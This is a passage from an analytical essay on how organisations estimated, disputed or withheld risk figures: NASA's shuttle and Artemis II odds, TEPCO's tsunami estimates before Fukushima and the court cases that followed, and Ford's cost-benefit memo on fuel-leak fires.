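| Johnson Space Center, 1985 | 1 in 100,000 | Engineering judgement |

(These figures cover slightly different events. The Wiggins range is for losing the shuttle and its payload during launch, Teledyne's figure is for the boosters, and Johnson's is for a fracture in a booster's casing or joints.)

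The J. H. Wiggins Company, a contractor, started from the record of earlier rockets. The committee overseeing its work thought this record overstated the risk because it included motors developed 10 to 20 years before. The committee "decided to assume" a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each booster. It also asked for a second calculation at 1 in 10,000, citing improvements NASA had made so the boosters could carry people.

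An earlier estimate was higher, and the committee could have lowered it under pressure or because the design had changed and newer motors were probably more reliable than old ones. But the committee cut the historical failure rate by a factor of between 17 and 29, and then by a further factor of ten, without calculating how much the improvements reduced the risk. Teledyne Energy Systems, which repeated the analysis for the US Air Force, complained that Wiggins had disregarded its own launch data and assigned risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction".

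NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis, going through worksheets of possible failures and giving each one a level on a scale. A fracture in the booster's casing or joints got level 2. In a separate table, level 2 was defined as "remote", with a probability of 1 in 100,000, which meant engineers could assume the hazard would never occur. The number was therefore only a label for a judgement that somebody had already made.

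On 28 January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, hot gas burned through the rubber seals in a joint of Challenger's right booster. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch and all seven astronauts died. Five weeks later NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a committee of Congress that a risk of 1 in 1,000 was probably "a little pessimistic". He said the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". A design objective is a goal, so it is not evidence that the shuttle was that safe.

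NASA does not seem to have settled on one official figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, drawing on Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of shuttle operations, gives the estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000.

### Feynman's engineers and managers

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

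When Feynman asked about the shuttle's main engines, the estimates divided less neatly between managers and engineers. NASA's managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, and the engineers who reported to them at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300. But engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer who advised NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. Rank alone can't explain the differences, because Rocketdyne's estimate also came from engineers. The estimates fit better with how much each group had to lose if the engines looked dangerous, though four estimates are only suggestive. Feynman did not settle on a motive. He wrote that managers exaggerated reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether for audiences inside or outside NASA.

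He also showed that engineers could make a rough estimate before an engine had destroyed a shuttle. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, mostly on test stands, and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his guess implied at least one surprise per 500 engine flights. He therefore saw no grounds for putting the chance of a mission failure from unknown engine faults alone below 1 in 500. Known problems, such as cracked turbine blades, added to that risk.

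For the boosters, Feynman used a count by the officer responsible for safety around the launch site. Of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs might lower the rate to 1 in 50. Feynman thought special care might get it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. By his estimates, the Wiggins committee was right to adjust the historical record but adjusted it far too much.

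NASA officials replied that records of unmanned rockets did not apply to the shuttle, because on a manned vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also pointed out that they were inconsistent, because they refused to estimate reliability from past failures yet cited NASA's high rate of past success. This is fairly strong evidence that their objection was not purely technical, since if the historical data were poor, NASA should have doubted its reassuring conclusion too.

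Before the accident, the shuttle's record could not have settled the argument. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3/24, or 1 in 8 (the exact figure is about 1 in 8.5), and also with the managers' 1 in 100,000. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was about 22% if the engineers' 1 in 100 was right, and about 1 in 4,000 if the managers' figure was right. The loss of Challenger was therefore far more informative than the earlier flights, because it was roughly 900 times more likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers'.

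### How the refusal fed itself

In its 1985 analysis, Johnson Space Center explained why NASA had decided early on not to use probabilities in designing the shuttle. It wrote that the amount of testing needed to verify such numbers "is not considered practical". That was true of a risk of 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 flights without a loss to verify. But as Feynman pointed out, a larger risk would produce near failures within a reasonable number of flights, and ordinary statistics could then be used to estimate it. NASA's argument against measuring the risk therefore assumed that the risk was tiny, which was the point in dispute.

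Once NASA had decided not to use probabilities, its engineers had little reason to collect the data needed to calculate them. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a record of how long, or how many times, the part has run. NASA kept no running-time indicators on shuttle components. George Rodney, its head of safety after the accident, said such records were not hard to get but were expensive and "a big bookkeeping problem". His deputy, James Ehl, said NASA's usual practice was to certify a component and stop taking data. In his view, 28 flights had given NASA the equivalent of three or four tests, though people assumed they had produced 28 times as much data.

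When Congress asked where the 1 in 100,000 figure had come from, Silveira answered that NASA had used engineering judgement because it didn't feel it had a statistical database. IEEE Spectrum calls this a Catch-22. NASA's technical objection to quantifying the risk was weak at first, but it became stronger with every flight for which nobody kept the records.

The gap mattered particularly for Challenger. Earlier flights had damaged the booster seals, and the damage was worse in cold launches. Challenger took off in record low temperatures. The commission repeatedly asked witnesses why nobody had systematically compared seal damage with temperature before the launch.

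Missing data was only part of the problem. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that NASA had relevant test results and engineering analyses but had not used them. A later analysis by Kaplan showed that NASA could have inferred a much higher risk from the shuttle's near misses alone.

NASA also discounted bad news that it did have. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials said that there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. He found similar reasoning about the cracked turbine blades. American aviation regulators count a crack as a failure, but some people at NASA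 proposed to count only a blade that broke completely, a definition by which no engine had ever failed.

Jones goes further and argues that NASA's decision to end risk analysis during Apollo was the ultimate cause of the Challenger accident, because it led the agency to choose a dangerous design with no escape system for the crew. This overstates the influence of risk estimates. Three years before the accident, Teledyne estimated the chance of a booster failure at about 1 in 100, yet two years later NASA's analysis put the chance of the kind of failure that destroyed Challenger a thousand times lower. Since NASA overrode that inconvenient estimate, it could presumably have overridden an earlier one too.

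### The return of probabilities

After the accident, the National Research Council panel recommended that NASA use quantitative methods to decide which critical items to fix first. Many people inside NASA resisted. Rodney said that for every PRA enthusiast he could find ten people equally convinced that it was oversold. Some thought NASA should spend the money on strengthening the shuttle instead. Paté-Cornell and Dillon reply that NASA would still have to know which part to strengthen. Others made a better objection, that the probabilities were too subjective to trust. But engineering judgement is subjective too, and Ray Williamson of the congressional Office of Technology Assessment told IEEE Spectrum that engineers didn't like to admit it.

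In two pilot studies of the method, analysts found that a few critical items accounted for most of the risk, and they identified several serious accident scenarios that NASA's earlier reviews had missed. They also found that an extra backup could do harm. The shuttle's auxiliary power units ran on hydrazine, which can burn or explode if it leaks, so each additional unit added another possible leak.

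NASA then had to pay for an independent estimate before it could launch Galileo. The estimate put the chance of losing a shuttle between launch and the release of its payload at 1 in 78, with an uncertainty of a factor of two either way. This was more than a thousand times the figure Silveira had defended in Congress. The same study found that the plutonium posed little danger to the public, and Galileo launched in October 1989. NASA had released an alarming number and continued to fly. This counts against the old fear of "irreparable harm", but not decisively, because people had already watched a shuttle break up on live television and knew that it was dangerous.

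In 1995 NASA funded its first attempt at a comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment of a shuttle mission. The assessment put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. The analysts lacked the resources to include some components and some outside hazards, such as tiny meteoroids hitting parts other than the heat-shield tiles. Including them would presumably have raised the estimate.

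A study of the shuttle's heat-shield tiles in the early 1990s attributed about 10% of the shuttle's total risk to the tiles. It found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that risk, so inspectors could concentrate on those. The study also warned that debris from the external fuel tank's insulation could damage the tiles, and Paté-Cornell and Dillon noted in 2001 that separate NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. In 2003 a piece of that insulation struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing another seven astronauts. The debris had hit the reinforced front edge of the wing rather than the tiles, so the analysts had not predicted this exact accident, but they had identified the source of the debris as a danger about ten years earlier.

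Publishing estimates did not make them reliable either. The New York Times (2005) reports that NASA put the odds of a catastrophe at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, then at 1 in 145, 1 in 161 and, by 1998, 1 in 254. In the early 2000s, more realistic assessments brought this back to 1 in 123. NASA had worked hard on the shuttle during those years, so some of the improvement may have been real. But *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which used 30 years of flight experience to reconstruct the risk at different dates, found that it barely improved over the first 25 flights and dropped significantly only after events like the loss of Challenger and Columbia, from which NASA learned what to fix. Over the whole programme, the risk fell by almost a factor of ten.

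NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, wrote in 2026 that managers had believed the chance of losing the crew on an early shuttle flight was 1 in 100, but that NASA later estimated it at 1 in 10. The later estimate is plausible but may be slightly high. At 1 in 10, the chance of flying 24 times without a loss is about 8%, so either NASA had been lucky or the risk was somewhat lower. If the estimate is roughly right, the engineers who told Feynman 1 in 100 were also far too optimistic, although they had no obvious reason to understate the risk.

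### The Artemis II briefing

Artemis II was the first crewed flight of NASA's new Moon programme. Its rocket, the Space Launch System, and its capsule, Orion, had flown together only once, without a crew, on Artemis I in 2022. On 12 March 2026, after a two-day readiness review, reporters repeatedly asked for the odds. Lori Glaze, the acting head of NASA's exploration programme, said "I wouldn't actually put a number on it" (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*).

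John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, gave fuller reasons, including "the small amount of data". He said that new rockets had historically succeeded on about half of their first flights, while a programme that flew regularly might expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 by its second or third launch. But Artemis had a gap of about three and a half years between its first two flights, so he said the mission's chance of failure was "probably not 1 in 50", and probably not 1 in 2 either.

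He also distrusted the models, saying "we can fool ourselves sometimes". NASA had pursued estimates of the chance of losing the mission or the crew, he said, "but I'm not sure we understand what they mean". The models ranked tiny meteoroids and orbital debris as the biggest single danger in human spaceflight, but he thought NASA's last two disasters had come from the violent climb to orbit.

It is unclear from this whether NASA was declining to make an estimate or withholding one. Honeycutt confirmed that NASA had worked on such figures, but the word "pursued" does not show whether anyone had finished one for this mission. A reader's comment under Zimmerman's *A day-by-day description of the entire Artemis-2 manned mission* reproduces the journalist Keith Cowing's notes of the briefing. In them, Bill Harwood of CBS asks whether a probabilistic risk assessment exists for Artemis II, and Honeycutt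 answers that NASA understands the risk of individual components and is looking at the whole "qualitatively". The wording may be unreliable because these are notes, not a transcript.

NASA had been more forthcoming about other missions. Wattles points out in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that the agency shared loss-of-crew and loss-of-mission figures during the shuttle era and has offered similar analyses for many missions since. The inspector general had also published several such figures in a report two days before the briefing.

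| Mission | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis I, without a crew | 1 in 125 | Estimated chance of losing Orion |
| First two Artemis Moon landings | 1 in 30 | Limit on the chance of losing the crew, from launch to splashdown |
| Lunar operations on those landings | 1 in 40 | Limit for that part of the mission |
| Commercial flight to the space station, 210 days | 1 in 200 | Limit on the chance of losing the crew |
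| Artemis II | None stated | |

Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* describes the 1 in 30 as a threshold, the most risk NASA will accept, whereas Wall treats it as an estimate consistent with Honeycutt's range. The threshold applies to missions that land on the Moon. According to NASA OIG's announcement, *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, the inspector general's report is about the landers, and Artemis II did not carry one. The threshold therefore does not show that Honeycutt was hiding an estimate of 1 in 30.

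If NASA limits the risk of losing the crew on a lunar landing mission to 1 in 30, somebody has to estimate that risk to find out whether a mission meets the limit. Subtracting the 1 in 40 allowed for lunar operations leaves about 1 in 120 for the launch, the journey and the return, which are roughly the stages Artemis II involved. This subtraction is crude, and NASA may well accept more risk on a first crewed flight. But an agency that sets such precise limits for flights in 2028 must think that the estimates are informative.

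The 1 in 125 for Artemis I is even harder to reconcile with the shortage of data. NASA published that number in 2022, before the rocket had ever flown, when it had less data than it did when it refused to give a number for Artemis II. The most obvious change is that Artemis II had people on board. In Cowing's notes, Honeycutt says that nobody asked him this question about Artemis I and that he understands why. He also says that he doesn't want people to think NASA is scared to fly.

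A more charitable explanation is that someone who had lived through the aftermath of Artemis I could reasonably trust the models less in 2026 than in 2022. The capsule came back with divots and cracks in its heat shield, which had not performed as NASA expected, and engineers spent more than a year working out why. The shuttle's history is another reason for caution, since NASA's estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more even when serious people made them. A figure of 1 in 125 would have sounded much more precise than it was.

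Honeycutt's argument about debris is weaker. Two accidents on the shuttle, which carried its crew beside the boosters and gave them no way to escape during launch, are fairly weak evidence of the dangers to a capsule on top of a rocket with an escape system. His suspicion may still be right, because models tend to leave out unforeseen failures, and a new rocket probably has more of those than a well-studied hazard like debris. But in that case the calculated risk is probably too low, and NASA could have published it with that warning.

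Honeycutt did in effect offer a range, from 1 in 2 to 1 in 50, which is more honest than a falsely precise figure. But the range described the chance that the mission would not go as planned. A rocket can fail without killing anyone if the capsule escapes, so the range was a poor guide to the danger to the crew. It also did not prevent alarming coverage. Honeycutt said NASA was "in a much better position" than 1 in 2, but Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* reported that the odds of the flight going exactly to plan were just a little better than a coin toss. He seems to have expected this, joking at the briefing that his remarks would make for good reading over the next few days.

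The technical objection was therefore a good reason to avoid a single, confident number, but it didn't justify leaving out a loss-of-crew figure altogether. It also can't easily explain why NASA had put a number on the chance of losing Orion on Artemis I. Concern about how the public would react fits that difference better, although the damage to the heat shield could account for some of it.

Artemis II took off on the evening of 1 April (NASA, 2026), and the crew came home safely after nine days. The rocket performed "nearly perfectly", according to Ars Technica's *NASA chose the right crew to launch a new era* (2026). The mission's success is very weak evidence of what the odds were beforehand. A crew facing a 1 in 10 chance of death would come home nine times out of ten, and two successful flights of a rocket are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%.

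## The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

Before the 2011 disaster at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had several estimates of the danger from tsunamis there. In 2008 its engineers learned that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant, which was designed for about 5.7 metres. Their managers asked an engineering society to study the question and left the defences unchanged. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the site. The plant lost power and cooling, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO later admitted that it had feared the consequences of disclosing such tsunami studies, but the courts have so far cleared the managers.

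### From 3 metres to 15.7

TEPCO originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the local height of a wave that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers issued a new method for estimating tsunami heights, and TEPCO used it to raise the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), the new figure seemed cautious because it was about twice the highest wave on record. But TEPCO assumed that no large tsunami would start off Fukushima itself, since there was no record of one.

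The records covered only about 400 years. By the rule of three, 400 years without a great tsunami is compatible with a yearly chance as high as 3/400, or about 1 in 130. Nuclear engineers generally ignore an event only if they expect it less than once in a million years. TEPCO's tsunami specialists relied on the method's safety margin to cover anything rarer than once in 400 years, and the company's safety departments did not press them to look further back.

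In July 2002 a government panel, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a forecast that contradicted TEPCO's assumption. According to the forecast, an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench off the Pacific coast, including the stretch off Fukushima. TEPCO could see that accepting the forecast would raise the design height. The company left the matter to the engineering society, which began work on a probabilistic method in 2003.

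The question became harder to put off in 2006, when the regulator told power companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines that also covered very unlikely tsunamis. By the end of 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers had decided to use the panel's forecast. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary took a model of the earthquake behind the 1896 Meiji Sanriku tsunami and moved it to the sea off Fukushima. It calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres, which was higher than the 10-metre ground level around reactors 1 to 4.

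This calculation showed how high the water could rise if such an earthquake happened there. TEPCO had separately estimated how likely the earthquake was.

### Turning earthquakes into a yearly chance

A probabilistic tsunami study starts with a list of places where an earthquake could raise a tsunami, and an estimate of how often each place produces one. For each source, analysts simulate many waves, varying the details of the earthquake, and count how often the water at the plant exceeds a chosen height. They multiply the two figures and add up the results for all the sources:

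yearly rate of exceeding height h = sum over all sources of (earthquakes per year × chance that the wave exceeds h)

When this rate is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one such wave in a year. Repeating the sum for different heights gives a hazard curve, which shows how the chance falls as the height rises.

If scientists disagree about whether a tsunami source exists, analysts can do the calculation under each view and average the results, giving more weight to the views that experts find more plausible. TEPCO took its weights from a survey of seismologists, tsunami researchers and its own engineers, in which the seismologists' opinions counted for more. Okuyama reports this in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter in a ten-year review of the accident that draws on evidence from the later trials.

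Suppose, hypothetically, that if a disputed theory is right, large earthquakes happen off Fukushima once every 1,000 years, and one in ten of them would send more than 10 metres of water to the plant. The chance of such a flood would then be 1 in 10,000 a year, plus 1 in a million from other sources. If experts give the theory a 50% chance of being right, the total falls to about 1 in 20,000. If they give it 10%, the total is about 1 in 90,000, which is still eleven times the level that nuclear engineers generally ignore. The scientific dispute lowers the estimate, but the risk isn't negligible unless nearly everyone rejects the theory.

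Okuyama gives these results from TEPCO's studies:

| Date | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | Wave above the 10-metre site | Slightly under 1 in 100,000 |
| May 2006 | Wave above 6 metres (trial calculation for reactor 5) | 1 in several thousand |
| Summer 2008 | Wave above the design height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Summer 2008 | Wave above the 10-metre site | 1 in tens of thousands |
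| End of 2010 | Wave above the 10-metre site | Slightly under 1 in 10,000 |

If the chance of a wave above the design height is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one in 40 years is about 4%. A wave just one metre above that height would have left the reactors unable to get rid of their heat. As early as June 2007, a member of TEPCO's management recognised that the chance of a wave exceeding the design height was probably not negligible.

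These figures were uncertain. TEPCO wrote in 2013 that the results differed significantly depending on which experts took part. But it later concluded that the immature methods had made tsunamis look too rare. Managers who distrusted the figures therefore had no good reason to assume the true risk was lower.

### The calculation that nobody finished

TEPCO does not seem to have estimated the chance that a tsunami would cause a meltdown, though it had most of the information it needed. Its civil engineers knew roughly how likely a wave higher than the site was, and some of its reactor engineers took it for granted that such a wave would flood the buildings and cut the power. If a meltdown then followed almost every time, the yearly chance of a meltdown caused by a tsunami was nearly the same as the yearly chance of the wave.

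The people who assessed tsunamis and the people responsible for equipment worked in different departments. In a presentation to outside monitors in October 2012, TEPCO (2012) acknowledged that the tsunami assessors had not realised that flooding the site would lead directly to a severe accident. The equipment staff used the wave height they were given without checking how cautious it was. This institutional explanation is fairly convincing because it does not assume that anyone was afraid of what the estimates would show.

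TEPCO published much more reassuring figures in 2002 and 2004, from probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) of its plants. The estimated yearly chance of damage to the containment, the structure meant to hold radioactive material in, was 1.0 to 1.5 in 100 million for each of reactors 1 to 4. The analysts had counted only accidents that began inside the plant, such as a loss of coolant, and left out earthquakes and tsunamis. By the end of 2010, TEPCO's estimate of the chance of a wave higher than the site was several thousand times the published figures for containment damage.

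TEPCO published those PRA results before the December 2004 tsunami study, so it was not hiding that study's tsunami figure at the time. But it later defended its inaction by saying that probabilistic assessment of tsunamis was still "under research and development" in March 2011. Given that concern about unreliable numbers, TEPCO should have hesitated to publish a figure of 1 in 100 million for a plant on an earthquake-prone coast.

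TEPCO partly withheld its tsunami estimates. It showed some of the results to the regulator, and in July 2008 one of its civil engineers, Makoto Takao, explained them to staff from other nuclear operators on the same coast. He argued that TEPCO already considered ground shaking with a yearly chance of about 1 in 100,000, so it should consider tsunamis that were equally likely. But TEPCO admitted in 2013 that it had hesitated to tell outsiders that a wave could exceed its assumptions, because it couldn't tell them that the risk of a nuclear disaster was zero.

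### The decision to wait

On 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, then the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, deferred acting on the 15.7-metre estimate. He had also seen the hazard curve and the engineers' proposals for a seawall and breakwater to protect the plant. A wall would have cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars). Muto decided to ask the engineering society to study the government panel's forecast and to keep the existing design height until it answered.

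Takao later testified that he "lost heart". Another engineer, Toshimichi Kaneto, said there was no technical material to overturn the forecast, so he expected the society to confirm that a large tsunami was possible. He thought TEPCO would build something eventually. Their manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as buying time. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a more senior manager who had opposed designing for 15.7 metres, told prosecutors that he had felt very uncomfortable with the figure, but admitted that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

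TEPCO did not formally commission the study until June 2009. That summer the civil engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan countermeasures, but a manager responsible for equipment asked Sakai how he could give busy manufacturers a problem with an undetermined water level, and Sakai had to agree. The level was undetermined because TEPCO had chosen to wait for the society, so the missing number became a reason for further delay, much as NASA's missing failure records had. TEPCO set up a working group in August 2010.

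Watertight doors and spare pump motors would have helped against tsunamis of many different heights, and a TEPCO document from February 2008 had listed such measures. The Japan Atomic Power Company, whose staff attended the July 2008 meeting, started waterproofing buildings at its Tokai Daini plant that December and finished in September 2009. Okuyama puts the cost there at 33 million yen, about a thousandth of the cost of TEPCO's wall.

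### What TEPCO said it had feared

In June 2012, under its old management, TEPCO published an accident report concluding that its employees could not have imagined such an earthquake and tsunami. Critics called the report self-justifying. TEPCO was much franker in the October presentation, where it said that one of the underlying causes of its poor tsunami assessment was a fear that disclosing tsunami risk studies would lead to an immediate shutdown.

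TEPCO's better-known admissions were about severe-accident measures, which limit the damage once an accident is under way, for example by venting gas from the containment. The company said there had been a "latent fear" that the plant would have to shut down until new measures were in place. It had also worried that admitting the measures were necessary would lead to litigation, and that nearby communities would conclude the existing plant was unsafe. The news agency AFP quoted some of these lines under the headline *Japan's TEPCO admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012). The headline was fair because TEPCO had made a separate admission about tsunami studies, but the quoted lines did not refer to those studies.

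TEPCO gave more detail in March 2013. Residents were already suing to revoke the permit of the Ikata nuclear plant, which another company owned, and the power companies feared that new safety requirements would hurt them in court. Their trade federation, which included TEPCO, strongly opposed a government plan to make severe-accident measures compulsory. TEPCO's designers assumed that if they acknowledged a need for tsunami defences, regulators and local communities would conclude that the existing plant was unsafe and demand excessive measures.

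These reasons concern incentives. If a company has led people to believe that a plant is perfectly safe, any improvement suggests that the plant was dangerous before, and even a very low probability of an accident contradicts that belief. TEPCO's risk management committee had discussed tsunamis only as a threat to the plant's licence.

Other reasons were institutional. Managers relied on the engineering society's authority and thought meeting official standards was enough. They also expected the public to accept a calculation more readily if it used a learned society's method. Designers believed they could not justify huge spending inside the company until PRA methods for earthquakes and tsunamis were reliable, and those methods took a long time to develop. TEPCO concluded that its fixation on perfecting the methods had delayed practical measures. A demand for better numbers is therefore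 not always a sign that an organisation takes a risk seriously.

The psychological reasons are less clear. TEPCO described overconfidence in its existing precautions and complacency about severe accidents in Japan. Yamashita's discomfort with the 15.7-metre figure may have been dread or ordinary disbelief. Neither is quite information avoidance, because the managers had commissioned the calculation and discussed the result.

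TEPCO wrote these admissions after the accident, when it had reasons to sound contrite. The government had taken control of the company, and Takafumi Anegawa, the engineer who led the reassessment, thought TEPCO could never run a nuclear plant again unless it showed more remorse than in its first report. But the corporate planning and corporate affairs departments fought the reassessment because it could harm former managers in court. The admissions are more credible because TEPCO had something to lose by making them, but they describe the organisation in general and do not show what Muto was thinking in July 2008.

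Records from just before the accident give some independent support. In February 2011 Takao told Muto that the regulator might issue instructions after the government panel published a revised forecast. Muto replied that this could have a "huge impact" and asked him to stay in close touch with the regulator. On 3 March TEPCO and other power companies met the officials preparing the forecast, and TEPCO asked them to reword a passage that could be read to mean that huge earthquakes like the ninth-century Jogan earthquake had struck repeatedly. By 8 March the officials had added that there was too little data to tell. TEPCO was trying to soften a public warning because of how people might use it, although it maintains that it only wanted the text to be accurate, and the data may have been insufficient.

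### The case for the managers

The former managers argued that the tsunami was unpredictable and that the studies were not credible, and they had some grounds for this. The forecast departed from earlier scientific opinion, and nobody had a record of a large tsunami starting off Fukushima. The 15.7-metre result depended on modelling one historical earthquake in a different place from where it happened. It is normal engineering practice to ask specialists to check such an assumption before building a very expensive wall.

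The earthquake was also far larger than forecast. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 16 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.2, so defences designed around the forecast might not have been enough. In hindsight, it is easy to forget that managers receive many warnings that come to nothing.

The scientific dispute was mainly a reason to delay the seawall, whose design depended on the tsunami's height, and a much weaker reason to delay watertight doors or backup power on higher ground. If Yamashita's statement to prosecutors is accurate, the managers overruled their engineers for reasons other than better science. Requesting a review was reasonable, but leaving the plant unprotected in the meantime was not, because TEPCO's own experts did not regard the yearly chance of such a tsunami as negligible.

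### What the courts decided

Japanese judges have disagreed about this. Public prosecutors dropped the criminal case, but a citizens' panel brought charges, Newsday reports. The charge was professional negligence over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice-presidents, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, in 2019, and a higher court upheld the verdict. Katsumata died in October 2024. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final, ending the only criminal trial over the accident (Arab News, 2025).

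Forty-eight shareholders who sued on TEPCO's behalf, however, won at first. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion. The judges found that the government panel's forecast had "considerable scientific reliability", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). They thought nuclear operators had a duty to prevent an accident even if the possibility was remote.

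On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling. The presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the forecast, but that it was not enough to create a legal duty to start building defences quickly, according to Nuclear Engineering International. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court did not regard the long-term predictions as "pressing data". The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

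These rulings depended largely on whether the executives could have foreseen the tsunami well enough to be legally responsible. A ruling that they could not have foreseen it in this sense does not imply that the estimates were wrong or that TEPCO was unafraid to disclose them. Still, the rulings strengthen the case that the forecast was open to reasonable doubt.

Evacuees have won damages from TEPCO but not from the state. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held that the government was not liable, and in January 2026 it dismissed the appeals in nine more group lawsuits, as *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* records. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of the 221 plaintiffs in another case. It cleared the government, finding that regulating TEPCO would hardly have prevented the accident, according to 张 (2026) in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*,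 a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In 2017, however, a court in Maebashi had found that raising the air intakes, or putting generators and switchgear on higher ground, would have been enough to prevent it.

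## Car makers, juries and the written risk analysis

TEPCO feared that admitting a need for new safety measures would help people who were suing nuclear operators. American car makers have faced this danger more directly, because lawyers have repeatedly used the companies' own calculations against them. In an American civil case each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so the family of someone who burned to death in a car may well obtain the engineers' memos. The jury can award compensatory damages, which pay for the harm, and punitive damages, which punish a company for intentional or reckless conduct.

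### The Ford Pinto memo

The most famous of these calculations comes from a 1970s Ford memo about fires after crashes. Its figures appear in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover* (1977). Ford multiplied the number of deaths, injuries and burned vehicles that a design change would prevent by a dollar value for each, and compared the total with the cost of the change.

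| Item | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | 200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | 67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | 700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of changing cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | 11 | $137.5 million |

On these figures the change would cost nearly three times what it was worth. The memo estimated 180 deaths among 12.5 million vehicles, or about one for every 69,000. Its most controversial figure was the $200,000 it assigned to each life. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist Viscusi (2015) objects that a sum of this size reflects what courts award a bereaved family, mostly for lost income, and leaves out what people would pay to avoid being killed.

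Economists usually measure this by the value of a statistical life. If workers accept an extra $500 a year for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work, 10,000 of them together receive $5 million for one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. Viscusi (2000), in *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life*, puts most estimates between $3 million and $9 million. With Ford's other figures unchanged, the design change would have been worth making at any value above about $690,000 per death. Prices rose roughly fourfold between the early 1970s and 2000, so that is about $2.7 million in 2000 dollars, just below Viscusi's range. People were poorer in the 1970s and might have paid less for safety, but the decision would at least have been close, rather than the clear "no" that Ford's analysis gave.

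Viscusi reports that Ford's memo analysed fires after rollovers, and that Ford did the study because the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, was considering a new rule. The Pinto's notorious weakness was a fuel tank that could catch fire when another car hit the Pinto from behind. The memo's 12.5 million vehicles are also several times the number of Pintos Ford ever built. Many people still remember the memo as Ford's decision to let Pinto drivers burn to save $11 a car, a belief the law professor Gary Schwartz corrected in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. He concluded that the memo could not show Ford balancing lives against dollars when it designed the Pinto, though he added that Ford might still have done so.

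In the case that made the Pinto infamous, a 1972 model stalled on a freeway and another car hit it. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived but was permanently disfigured. According to the appeal judgment in Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*, after a six-month trial the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. Grimshaw later had to give up all but $3.5 million of the punitive award. Viscusi writes that lawyers used the rollover memo in court to portray Ford as callous, but he doesn't show that it influenced this jury.

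The misunderstanding has lasted. In 2000, MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* still described Ford as using the analysis to reject an $11 change to each Pinto. A company therefore has some reason to fear a written estimate, even a sound one, because it can't control what people will later think the document was about.

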